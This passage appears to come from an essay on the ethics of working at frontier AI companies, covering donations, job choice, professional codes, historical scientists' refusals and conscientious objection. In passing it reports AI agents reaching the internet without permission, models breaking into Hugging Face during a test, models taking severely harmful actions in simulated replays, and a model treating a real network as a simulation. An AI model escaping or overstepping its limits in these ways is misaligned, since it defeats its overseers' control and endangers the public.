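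None of this is certain, because the founders' pledges are revocable and the share price could collapse before anyone sells. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee wrote that much of the giving was still confidential, and that many staff had probably used money from earlier sales to exercise more options, hoping to give more later. A critic replied that there is no point being a rich philanthropist if the world ends before the money is spent. Waiting to give makes less sense for someone who thinks the next two years are the decisive period for AI safety than for someone supporting a university over the next fifty.

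Money may also not be what safety research needs most. Bengio says LawZero has a plan to raise billions but lacks time and skilled people. If that is true of similar organisations, an excellent researcher would help them more by working for them than by working at a frontier company and sending them money. Donations from AI company staff also put an organisation's independence at risk, because one that gets most of its income from Anthropic shareholders may hesitate to publish a report that would lower the share price.

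The third premise is about size. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000. For an employee whose work adds one in a billion to the chance of extinction, and for one whose work adds one in a million, saving as many lives as they endanger on average would cost:

8 expected deaths × $5,000 = $40,000

8,000 expected deaths × $5,000 = $40 million

An administrator with valuable stock options could easily donate the first sum, but few engineers could donate the second. Estimates of the risk differ by much more than a factor of a thousand, so a donor can't be sure which calculation applies to them.

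Even a gift large enough to outweigh a harm may not cancel it. If a company emits a tonne of carbon dioxide and removes a tonne at the same time, it leaves nobody worse off. But a driver who races through a village and then gives money to a distant hospital has still put the villagers in just as much danger, even if the gift saves more lives than the driving endangered.

An AI engineer who gives to malaria charities is like the driver. The gifts do good, but they don't reduce the risk that the engineer's work imposes, and human extinction would also kill the people the charities saved. An engineer who funds safety research is more like the company, if the research lowers the chance of extinction by at least as much as the engineer's work raises it. In that case, the same people face no more risk than before. It is hard to know whether the research achieves that, since some of it may help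 companies build stronger models sooner.

Someone who judges acts only by their results won't care about this distinction, because on their view the malaria gifts are enough if they save more lives than the work takes. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be exposed to serious risk will say that the villagers still have a complaint, however many hospital patients the driver saves. This view seems closer to how we treat other dangerous conduct, since a court wouldn't let a drunk driver off because of a generous donation. Giving to AI safety is therefore a better answer to the people at risk than giving the same amount to an unrelated cause, but only if the gifts reduce the risk.

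Carlsmith chose to accept Anthropic equity for the time being, partly because he could donate it, but also for security, freedom and his family. He says that whether the world should be glad his colleagues took equity depends on how much they end up giving and to what. He also asks whether companies should pay safety staff in cash instead. Staff could still donate the cash, but they would no longer lose money by recommending that the company stop. However, if the cash came to less than other researchers' total pay, some talented people would probably choose to work on making models more powerful.

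An employee who decides that the work is wrong can also quit and give away what they have already earned. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. Leaving avoids adding to the danger for the sake of future donations, though he will have less to give than if he had stayed until his Anthropic shares vested.

### Which jobs, if any

80,000 Hours thinks these arguments lead to different answers depending on the role, the company and the person. Its advice draws on three surveys of people it considers experts.

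It favours jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, including safety research, information security and some work on company policies. Most other jobs, including research on more powerful models, marketing, recruitment and operations, mainly help the company grow and speed up progress. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company enough to be enthusiastic about its success. Its rule of thumb is not to do work whose main effect is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions.

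The choice of company matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that promoting such a company to the public is not. It advises applicants to judge companies by actions that require sacrifice rather than by statements, and to remember that staff are a biased source because the company selected them partly for believing in it.

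It also asks whether the applicant understands the risks, thinks independently and could afford to leave. It suggests keeping friends and savings outside the company and watching for changes in the job. It has heard that the company steered some applicants for safety roles towards other work.

Parts of the advice are out of date. 80,000 Hours ranked work done after pretraining as less likely to speed up progress, but reinforcement learning at that stage has since become one of the main ways companies make models more capable. 80,000 Hours also cites a comparison by AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks companies' safety practices, which gave Anthropic the highest overall score for avoiding extreme risks, but that was before the company gave up its unilateral commitments. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,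 who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other people concerned about AI risk advise every engineer who asks against working at a frontier AI company. They argue that the companies' main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer, that no company has a workable plan for controlling it, and that most of their safety work serves as an excuse for further progress without solving the hard problems. A researcher good enough to be hired could do useful work elsewhere, for example in government, at METR, or at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

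Both sides would tell a pretraining engineer or a marketing manager to refuse in most cases. They disagree mostly about people such as the security engineer and the safety researcher, for whom a blanket refusal seems too strong. If a criminal group could steal a frontier model, someone who prevents the theft has made the public safer, even if the company should never have trained the model. But almost everyone who wants a job at a frontier AI company can describe it as an exception, and a blanket rule has the practical advantage of protecting people from talking themselves into taking it.

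A junior engineer may have another reason to join. They could spend a few years making models more powerful, learn how frontier AI works and then move into safety. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted defended this by noting that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more person would add only a six-thousandth to the field. But if the whole field raised the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and the new researcher were responsible for a six-thousandth of that, the expected cost would be:

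1% × 1/6,000 × 8 billion people ≈ 13,300 deaths

The engineer would have to expect their later work to prevent more than that, and be confident that they will make the move. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out such plans, but it is wary of them because people can use them to justify unethical acts. It recommends looking first for a job that teaches the same skills with less danger, such as building medical software with existing AI. If catastrophe could come within a few years, as many of these people fear, the engineer may not have time for the second half of the plan.

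### The facts in dispute

People who weigh the benefits differently often disagree about how much safer a delay would make AI. Anthropic has postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, which offers a small test of this. In simulated replays of one of the 2026 incidents, its newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time. If researchers use the extra time to bring that figure close to zero, and the improvement carries over to situations they didn't train for, the case for further delays will be stronger. If they make no progress, waiting may be less useful than Amodei hopes, but his belief that careful developers can make the risk very small will also look weaker.

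The argument for leading depends on how rivals respond. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt similar rules, that will be evidence for a race to the top. If they use the time to catch up, that will support Amodei's claim that others won't stop, but weaken the case that they follow a good example.

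Safety researchers lack information about how often their findings change what a company does. Companies announce when they delay a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which Amodei says it held back from February to June 2026. They have less reason to announce when they release a model over their own staff's objections. An evaluator with an employee's access could count both the delays and the releases that staff opposed.

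The case for earning to give depends on donations that mostly haven't been made yet. Anthropic's staff will be able to sell many more shares after the company reports its 2026 results early next year. Outsiders will then start to learn how much of the money goes to charity, how much of that goes to making AI safer, and how soon the recipients can use it.

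## Professional duty and earlier refusals by scientists

People deciding whether to join a frontier AI company mostly have to work out for themselves how much risk to the public is acceptable. A structural engineer, by contrast, is not allowed to approve a bridge design that falls short of the safety standard, however confident they are that the bridge will stand.

Computing societies have codes of ethics, but nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. No licensing board backed Joseph Rotblat, Norbert Wiener and David Parnas when they refused military work between 1944 and 1985. Each gave reasons that AI researchers can test against their own situation.

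### Professional duty and private conscience

Members of a profession have specialised knowledge that outsiders can't easily check. They usually have some control over who may practise, and in return they accept duties to the public that limit what an employer can order them to do. Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about an earlier professional code for computing, explain that professional associations have used codes to establish their status and persuade the public that they deserve to regulate themselves. Self-regulation also requires deterring misconduct, so associations combined the code with a board that reviewed members' behaviour.

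A professional duty applies to everyone in the role, while private conscience binds only the person who has it. A vegetarian engineer may refuse to design a slaughterhouse, but a colleague who designs it has done nothing unprofessional. Both engineers have a professional duty not to approve a slaughterhouse whose roof is likely to collapse.

Licensing weakens the argument that someone else will do the work. If the law reserves a task for licensed engineers, and the rules forbid all of them to approve an unsafe design, a client whose engineer refuses can't simply hire a more willing one, because the replacement would have to risk their licence. An AI researcher who refuses can't count on a replacement being bound by similar rules.

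### What three codes require

Many AI researchers could join the Association for Computing Machinery, whose current code of ethics is ACM (2018), or IEEE, a society for electrical, electronics and computing engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers in the United States, and its code is the strictest of the three on refusing work.

| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
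|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | The public good is always the primary consideration | Members hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | Engineers hold public safety, health and welfare paramount |
| Reporting danger | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | If overruled when life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
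| Refusing work | A professional's own ethical judgment is the final guide to taking an assignment | No rule | Don't complete or sign substandard plans; if the client insists, notify the authorities and withdraw |

Only the ACM has a rule specifically about machine learning. Under it, developers should take "extraordinary care" with the risks, and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. A company could comply by testing each model repeatedly, so the rule is less strict than it sounds. It also covers deployment, but the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

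About a month before the June alert at OpenAI, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. All three codes would require a member in that position to tell someone. NSPE's code would also require an engineer whose managers overruled them to report the danger outside the company if life or property were at risk. The appropriate authority for a bridge might be the city's building department, but it is much less clear who that would be for a frontier model.

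The codes also limit confidentiality. ACM lets members reveal confidential information if it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code, but only to appropriate authorities. NSPE's ethics board has held that public safety takes precedence over a client's confidentiality. In one case, an engineer inspecting an apartment building learned from the client about dangerous electrical and mechanical faults. He mentioned them briefly in a confidential report and told nobody else. The board criticised him for simply going along with the client.

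On money, ACM tells members to resist inducements to ignore the harm that poor work could do. NSPE forbids engineers to accept outcome-based commissions that could compromise their judgment. It also requires them to disclose who is paying when they make technical statements for an interested party. An evaluator whose shares may rise in value when a model ships has a similar conflict of interest, although equity is not a commission.

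### Who can be punished

ACM wrote its code of ethics for anyone who uses computing in an impactful way, but it can discipline only its members and those of its special interest groups. It may decline a complaint if another organisation has a more substantial interest in the matter. The penalties in its enforcement procedure range from a letter of admonishment to bans from conferences or journals and, at worst, expulsion, which would not prevent a researcher from continuing to train models.

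IEEE has similar powers. Under the bylaws in IEEE (2022), its directors can reprimand members, demote them from a senior grade, suspend them or expel them. The directors can also publish a statement, advise a court on the ethical principle involved, or otherwise support engineers who endanger their livelihoods by following the code. But that help is discretionary, and a worried employee may struggle to get it. IEEE's *Ethics Reporting Line* does not accept complaints about members' employers and refers members with such concerns to their own lawyers or to the employer.

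State boards can take away an engineer's licence under their own rules, but NSPE can't. But many American engineers who work for manufacturers don't need a licence. Starting in 2013, software engineers could take a licensing exam, but the body that ran it dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. Engineering societies haven't always wanted more regulation. In an older edition of its policies, IEEE offered to help develop registration exams but also recommended keeping legal restrictions on qualified engineers to a minimum.

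An engineer who follows a professional code can end up worse off than one who ignores it. NSPE discusses an engineer who rejected a shipment as unsafe. His supervisor overruled him, then fired him for insubordination when he took the problem to senior management. After losing his job, he reported the danger to a federal agency. Whether he did his duty is a separate question from whether the law protects someone like him.

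### Whether AI researchers have professional duties

One could reasonably argue that AI researchers have no professional duty to refuse dangerous work. They come from computer science, physics, mathematics and other fields, with no common exam, and those who have joined neither ACM nor IEEE have not promised to follow either code. The field also has no standard of care for catastrophic risk, meaning no agreed level of caution that any competent practitioner would take. Surgeons can describe the standard a colleague violates by ignoring an infection. But while an AI researcher who trains a model despite a 1% chance of catastrophe may be doing something terrible, some well-qualified colleagues would call the estimate absurd. On this view, researchers who refuse are following their consciences, and they claim too much authority if they call that a professional duty.

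Dent gives the opposite answer. He argues that AI researchers, like doctors and lawyers, have a personal ethical obligation because their work can do harm and because people trust it without understanding its limits. That argument doesn't depend on a licence, and doctors swore oaths to their patients long before governments licensed them. But the duties Dent proposes are fairly modest. He wants researchers to consider how a system might fail, how many people a failure would hurt and how badly, and to tell clients about the trade-offs they made. He doesn't argue for a duty to refuse a project, and he thinks a formal framework may emerge only with time.

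Dent seems right about honesty and care. An evaluator who hides a dangerous test result has failed in a duty that any competent evaluator would recognise, whether or not they belong to ACM. His argument doesn't establish when to refuse, because researchers haven't agreed on when a model is too dangerous to build. Under ACM's rules, if no appropriate standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to make sure that someone develops one. ACM wrote this rule for systems that become part of society's infrastructure, but it is useful here because a researcher who can't say where the limit on risk should be may still have a professional duty to help set it.

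### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Rotblat was a Polish physicist whose wife and family were still in Poland when Germany invaded. In 1944 he followed his mentor, James Chadwick, to the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb. According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of an interview with him, he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

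Rotblat doubted this reason almost as soon as he arrived, because the Germans seemed unlikely to succeed. But he could not be sure that they wouldn't find a shortcut, he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, so he kept working, unhappily. *Rotblat Account*, a museum's extract from his memoir, begins with a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when, he writes, the project's military head, Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat stayed until late that year, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its project long before. He resigned and left for England before Christmas.

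American officials nearly stopped Rotblat from leaving the Manhattan Project. They showed Chadwick a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy, according to *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about his work. His belongings disappeared on the train home. Officials also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his resignation could not persuade any of them to follow. The project tested its first bomb in July 1945, less than seven months after he left.

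Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash, an organisation that brings scientists together to discuss disarmament.

Rotblat first explained his departure publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). He wrote that colleagues who had moral doubts gave several reasons for staying. Most commonly, they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that the scientists with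 doubts were a minority, and that most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

The war with Japan was the best reason to stay, because Germany's failure didn't end it. Waiting for the test was much riskier, because only three weeks passed between the test and the destruction of Hiroshima. About 70 project scientists in Chicago signed a petition in July 1945 asking the president not to use the bomb before giving Japan a chance to surrender on published terms, but it seems never to have reached him. Scientists who stayed had more influence after the war, when their lobbying helped put American atomic research under civilian control.

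Rotblat's reason for joining resembles the argument that careful AI developers must keep up with reckless ones. It depended on what the rival was doing, and he left when that changed. AI researchers are unlikely to get such clear news, since their companies' rivals are real and show no sign of giving up. They can still decide in advance what would make them leave, such as their company abandoning a particular safety commitment. Rotblat's months of unhappy work suggest that this is easier to decide before a project than in the middle of one.

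The comparison is weaker in other ways. The bomb's makers intended it to kill people, whereas nobody at an AI company intends a catastrophe. AI researchers who resign can also usually say why, as Coxon did, though they may have to leave out confidential details.

### Norbert Wiener withholds a paper

Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had no general objection to military research. During the war he developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of a paper he had written for the government.

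Wiener (1947) published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*. He wrote that scientists normally gave information to anyone who seriously asked for it, but that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it was clear that this was not necessarily innocent. He thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He also promised not to publish future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

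Wiener knew his refusal would not keep the paper from the company. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the researcher to request it there. He called his protest *pro forma*, but was glad the paper was out of print, because this gave him a chance to raise the moral issue. He drew other scientists' attention to the letter so they could make their own decisions if someone asked them for similar help.

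Wiener gave up little by refusing, since he had a secure post and the request came from someone else's employer. His promise about future work was a greater sacrifice, because a scientist's career depends on publishing. The missile programmes went ahead. Fenwick (1947), writing in a socialist newspaper under the title *Pure Science*, called the refusal honourable, especially when most scientists seemed content to enjoy their new prestige and unexpected pay rises. But he thought it was of limited use, and that Wiener's critics had the more logical case despite their lower moral standards.

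Scientists who helped with missiles had a better case than Wiener allowed. He was wrong that the weapons could protect nobody, because guided missiles can shoot down bombers, and accurate ones can sometimes destroy a target without flattening the city around it. Someone could also believe that the United States needed missiles to deter the Soviet Union. Wiener understood the technology as well as almost anyone and still misjudged its uses. That should worry AI researchers who are confident about where their work will lead, whether they join or refuse.

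Wiener's letter is most relevant to AI researchers who move between companies or talk to people at other firms. An hour spent explaining a training method to a rival might speed up the race more than months of ordinary work. But Wiener could decide what to do with his new ideas, while an AI company usually owns its employees' work and can use it without asking them. Although employees can keep an idea from a rival, they generally can't withhold it from their employer without refusing part of the job.

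Wiener disliked secrecy too. He warned that continuing the wartime limits on discussion among scientists in peacetime would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist". A chemist who writes questions for an unnamed AI company has this problem, because it is hard to take responsibility for a project without being allowed to understand it.

Besides refusing, Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the American car workers' union, in 1949 to warn him about what automatic machinery would do to factory workers. He mentioned in the letter that he had repeatedly tried to reach the labour movement.

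### David Parnas resigns from "Star Wars"

In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles obsolete. This led to the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", which was meant to detect and destroy missiles in flight. Its managers invited Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, to join a panel on the computing it would need. Members received $1,000 a day, roughly $3,000 in today's money. The Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* describes a panel of ten, while Mohr's (1985) *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* mentions nine scientists.

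Parnas did not oppose defence work. He had a security clearance, had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. After two weeks of writing position papers for the panel, he decided the project could not succeed, and resigned on 28 June 1985.

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays Parnas submitted with his resignation. His argument starts with how software differs from most other engineering. A small change in the load on a beam causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test some loads and trust their calculations for those in between, but a program can work perfectly for one input and fail completely for the next. Large programs also have far too many possible states to test every one, so programmers make them reliable by using them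 under realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong.

Missile defence software would have to tell warheads from decoys without knowing in advance what either looked like, and it would run on a network that the enemy was trying to destroy. Nobody could rehearse a real attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, people could never have good reason to trust it. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he points out that a country that didn't trust its missile defence could not give up nuclear deterrence, so the project would fail at its main purpose.

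Parnas explained his objection to the money in another essay, "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility". He wrote that other scientists had not disputed his technical conclusions, but told him the programme was worth continuing because it would pay for good computer science. Parnas thought it was like fraud to take money for a shield while knowing it was impossible. Colleagues also said the government would spend the money anyway. He accepted that his resignation would not stop the programme, but replied that there would be no programme if everyone who shared his judgment refused to take part.

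Parnas's fee of $1,000 a day was ordinary compensation for an expert's honest opinion, even if that opinion was that the project was hopeless. NSPE's code requires engineers to tell clients when they believe a project will fail, and Parnas could have done that and kept his seat. But he thought it unprofessional to go on taking money for a goal he believed impossible.

Parnas's critics said he had judged too quickly, since the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. Charles Seitz, a member who stayed, told the Los Angeles Times that he wasn't convinced the system was either feasible or infeasible. Seitz therefore had a good reason to stay, since he could take the money without believing that the goal was impossible. A panel that loses its doubters may also give worse advice. The remaining members reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the designers made the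 system much less centralised. They had some influence on the design, but they also gave the project an endorsement that Parnas thought it didn't deserve.

Parnas gave up his future fees when he resigned but kept his professorship. The hypothetical Anthropic engineer who leaves after two years gives up $817,000, as much as Parnas would have earned in 817 days on the panel, or about 270 days if his fee is adjusted for inflation. Parnas's CV lists a 1987 Norbert Wiener award for professional and social responsibility. The government never built the shield Reagan had described and ended the programme in its original form in 1993. The programme's cost and the end of the Cold War were major reasons, so it would be wrong to credit Parnas.

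His argument about testing applies well to superintelligence. Developers can't safely rehearse the moment when a system first becomes able to escape their control. Tests can also mislead them, as Anthropic found when Mythos 5 treated a real network as a simulation. But huge numbers of people use AI companies' models every day and expose ordinary faults, an advantage the missile programme lacked. That experience will help less if the most dangerous faults appear only in much more capable models.

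Parnas also expected the product not to work, while many AI researchers fear theirs will work too well. The AI worker closest to his position is a safety researcher who takes a salary to make superintelligence controllable but privately believes this can't be done in time. If the researcher tells the company and the public so, they mislead no one. If the researcher lets the company and the public believe the problem is nearly solved, Parnas's charge of fraud seems fair.

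### The pledge against missile-defence money

Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began organising a collective refusal the same year Parnas resigned. Signatories of their pledge called the missile-defence programme ill-conceived and dangerous, and promised not to seek or accept its funding. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including some 3,700 professors. More than half of the faculty in the country's twenty leading physics departments signed.

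The pledge made it harder for officials to claim that scientists supported the project, but it didn't stop the research, because the programme could still pay defence contractors, government laboratories and academics who hadn't signed. Some signers gave up very little, since they worked in fields the programme would never have funded or could get grants elsewhere. A young researcher without a permanent post had more to lose by signing. Those who took the money could argue that research on lasers or computing would be useful even if the shield failed, or that a defence that stopped only some missiles would still save many lives.

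The AI employees who signed the July 2026 letter called on the US government to support tools for slowing AI development, but did not promise to refuse any work or pay. A promise like the physicists' would cost them far more, because they would give up their jobs and unvested equity, while the physicists gave up only one possible source of grants. It might also achieve more, because the missile programme could manage without most university physicists, but a frontier AI company would struggle to train its next model if half its researchers refused to work on it.

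## Conscientious objection at work

Unlike the physicists who turned down missile-defence grants, an engineer at a frontier AI company who refuses a project is refusing part of the job. This is conscientious objection, which means openly refusing to take part in an activity because one's moral convictions forbid it.

Suppose a manager asks an engineer to train a model to break into computer systems. The engineer is a conscientious objector if they refuse, give a moral reason and carry on with their other work. Resigning would end their work on projects they approve of as well. Whistleblowing means disclosing a danger to people able to act on it, which the engineer could do while still training the model. In a strike, employees stop work together to win something from their employer, while an objector can act alone and ask only to be excused from the task.

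Civil disobedience is openly breaking a law to change a law or policy. Refusing a task usually breaks no law, though it may breach a contract. An engineer who pretends to cooperate but secretly spoils a training run is committing sabotage, which deceives colleagues and could leave a hidden fault in a model that the public later uses.

Some protests are hard to classify. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes "research strikes" that Google DeepMind staff were considering in May 2026. Staff would keep their jobs but avoid work likely to improve important products such as Gemini. Like conscientious objectors, they would refuse particular tasks, but they would do so to put pressure on Google.

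### Soldiers who object to one war

In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on the cases of two men who refused to fight in Vietnam. Gillette was willing to fight in a war of national defence or a United Nations peacekeeping operation, but thought the Vietnam war unjust and did not report for induction. Negre, a devout Catholic, reached the same view of the war after infantry training and asked the army to discharge him. Nobody disputed their sincerity, but they lost because Congress had exempted only people "conscientiously opposed to participation in war in any form".

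The judges gave mostly practical reasons for upholding that limit. Someone's belief that a particular war is unjust can change with events, or depend on a view of the facts that most people would call mistaken. Officials would struggle to separate conscience from ordinary political disagreement. A more articulate or better advised man might escape service while another with the same complaint did not, and people who thought the system unfair might become cynical about serving.

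The judges also justified the exemption on the grounds that trying to turn a sincere objector into an effective soldier is hopeless, and that Congress had recognised that acting on conscience has value in a democracy. Objectors had to show that their opposition was sincere and based on "religious training and belief", according to *Clay, aka Ali v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court case involving the boxer Muhammad Ali. But by then the court had extended the exemption to moral and ethical beliefs that play a similar role in someone's life, according to the First Amendment encyclopedia at MTSU, a Tennessee university.

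Most objectors at AI companies resemble Gillette. They are willing to build AI, but object to building a particular capability or working for a particular customer. Someone who opposed AI in any form would be unlikely to have applied for the job, so a company that copied the American military rule would excuse almost nobody.

The court's worries are less serious in a company. An engineer who asks to leave a prestigious project has much less to gain by inventing an objection than a man who might die if drafted.

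### Pharmacists who won't fill a prescription

Medicine offers AI companies a better model, because doctors, nurses and pharmacists can often decline one procedure without opposing the rest of their profession. But their refusal may keep a patient waiting for care. McLean, in *Conscientious Refusal*, describes a student who took a prescription for birth control pills to a K-Mart in Menomonie, Wisconsin, in July 2002. Neil Noesen, the only pharmacist on duty, refused to fill it because he was a devout Catholic.

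A common compromise is to let pharmacists refuse but require them to send the patient to someone who will help. Some objectors reject this too, because they think a referral would make them complicit. U.S. Pharmacist, a trade journal, describes a supervisor who offered to let a pharmacist serve only men, and women past childbearing age. The pharmacist wanted someone else to screen every customer and phone call first. The supervisor then offered to excuse him from dealing with customers in person if he answered the phone and passed on the calls he objected to. He refused, and the supervisor fired him on his fifth day.

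Objections in medicine, as in AI, can depend on disputed facts. In a law review article on pharmacists who refuse to fill prescriptions, Spreng argues that evidence supports the claim that the pill can sometimes cause an early abortion, but acknowledges that research findings differ. An employer can excuse a pharmacist who believes this without sharing the belief, and an AI company could likewise excuse an engineer even if it thinks the engineer's estimate of the danger is far too high.

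Refusing to train a model rarely deprives anyone of urgent help, so AI companies have less reason than pharmacies to reject objectors. Staff who monitor dangerous tests are an exception. An on-call engineer who walks out while AI agents are escaping onto the internet puts the public in more danger, so the engineer should hand the job over before leaving.

### Whether a company should accommodate objectors

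One argument for accommodating objectors is that it protects their integrity, which Williams thought George the chemist would lose by working on weapons. People who must violate their deepest convictions to keep their jobs suffer a serious loss, even if those convictions are mistaken. It is better not to impose that loss if a willing colleague can do the work.

Another argument is that everyone makes moral mistakes, including executives. If a company forces out everyone who objects to a project, it loses the people most likely to notice that the project has gone wrong. Objectors can be wrong too, which is a good reason to let them step aside from a project without letting them stop it.

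The burden on colleagues is a more serious objection. Somebody else has to do the refused work, possibly an engineer who has the same doubts but can't risk losing a work visa. A company can reduce this problem by asking for volunteers. If it can't find enough, it may be unable to excuse everyone and still run the project, but it has also learned something important about what its staff think.

A manager can't be certain that an objection is sincere, and an engineer might invent one to get out of dull work or night shifts. To discourage this, the company could offer objectors less sought-after work at the same pay, which most sincere objectors would accept. Making this work deliberately miserable would be a mistake, because it would punish sincere objectors too.

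Accommodation can also help a dangerous project run more smoothly. Once the critics have moved elsewhere, the remaining staff may find it easier to agree that everything is fine. Companies should therefore let objectors keep raising concerns about a project after they leave it.

### Grace Pierce and the diarrhoea drug

In 1975, Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. The company was developing a liquid version of loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, a sweetener whose safety was in dispute. Her project team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and might have developed one with less saccharin in about three months. But everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. Pierce, the team's only medical doctor, believed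 that continuing would violate her Hippocratic oath.

Her supervisor took her off the project and asked her to choose other work at the same salary. She saw this as a demotion, so she resigned and then sued. In her resignation letter, she wrote that he had questioned her competence and that managers considered her non-promotable.

Pierce had worked "at will", which under American law meant that either side could end her employment at any time without giving a reason. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the Supreme Court of New Jersey created an exception to this rule but decided that Pierce didn't qualify for it. The exception lets employees sue if an employer fires them for refusing to violate a "clear mandate of public policy". Such a mandate can come from legislation, regulations, court decisions and sometimes a professional code of ethics, but not from an employee's personal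 morals alone.

Pierce had argued that saccharin was controversial, without claiming that it would necessarily harm anyone. Ortho also couldn't test the drug on people until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed it. The judges thought the Hippocratic oath too general to forbid research at that stage. They warned that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued. Their warning is a good argument against giving Pierce a veto, but a weaker one against letting her work on something else, because reassigning her would not have stopped the project.

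The judges said the case would be "far different" if Ortho had insisted on human tests after the FDA refused permission. They said other professional codes might express public policy, but Pierce hadn't relied on any. Employees could still sue over the express terms of a contract. The judges didn't decide whether someone who resigns can claim wrongful discharge, because the appeal didn't challenge the trial judge's refusal to dismiss the case on that ground.

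Justice Pashman, who dissented, thought Pierce deserved a trial. He argued that the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and the American Medical Association's guidelines all restrict doctors' participation in dangerous experiments, and that any of them could provide the mandate the majority required.

Employees have a much stronger case if the task is illegal. The *Pierce* opinion cites the case of an X-ray technician who said she had lost her job for refusing to perform catheterisations, which the law didn't allow her to do. A New Jersey court let her case proceed. By contrast, a Colorado court rejected the claim of a nurse who had refused to cut her staff's overtime because she feared for patients. The supreme court of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, ruled in 1980 that a worker could sue if his employer fired him for refusing to join an illegal price-fixing scheme.

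New Jersey strengthened the protection in 1986 with its Conscientious Employee Protection Act. The act covers employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or incompatible with a clear public policy on health, safety or the environment. Federal law separately requires employers to accommodate sincere religious objections unless the burden on the business is substantial, but an estimate of the chance of extinction is unlikely to count as a religious belief.

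An AI engineer who refuses a project because of a 10% risk of catastrophe is in much the same position as Pierce, since other experts dispute the risk and no law forbids the work. The ACM's code of ethics might not help, because it makes a professional's own ethical judgment the final guide in deciding whether to take an assignment, and the New Jersey judges refused to protect individual judgment. An engineer who refused to falsify a safety report required by a state AI law would have a far better case.

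### What researchers said they would do

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from September and October 2019 of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each saw two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random, and said whether they supported other researchers working on them. Those opposed then said what they would do if their own organisation took up the work.

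| Military use | Strongly opposed to researchers working on it | Opponents who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | Less than 1% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | 4% |
| Logistics | 6% | 8% |

Many more of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would avoid the project themselves (75%) than said they would resign or threaten to (42%). Of everyone asked, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

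These figures are old, and they measure intentions. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, so fewer of them would have had to give up valuable equity. Threatening to resign is also much easier than resigning, and Zhang and colleagues counted both together. The survey also followed a successful protest. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon computer-vision project, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

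### Refusals over military AI since 2025

In February 2025, Google removed its public commitment not to build AI for weapons. A year later, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic was in effect a selective objector: it was willing to work with the military but refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products, while OpenAI and xAI accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Fortune (2026).

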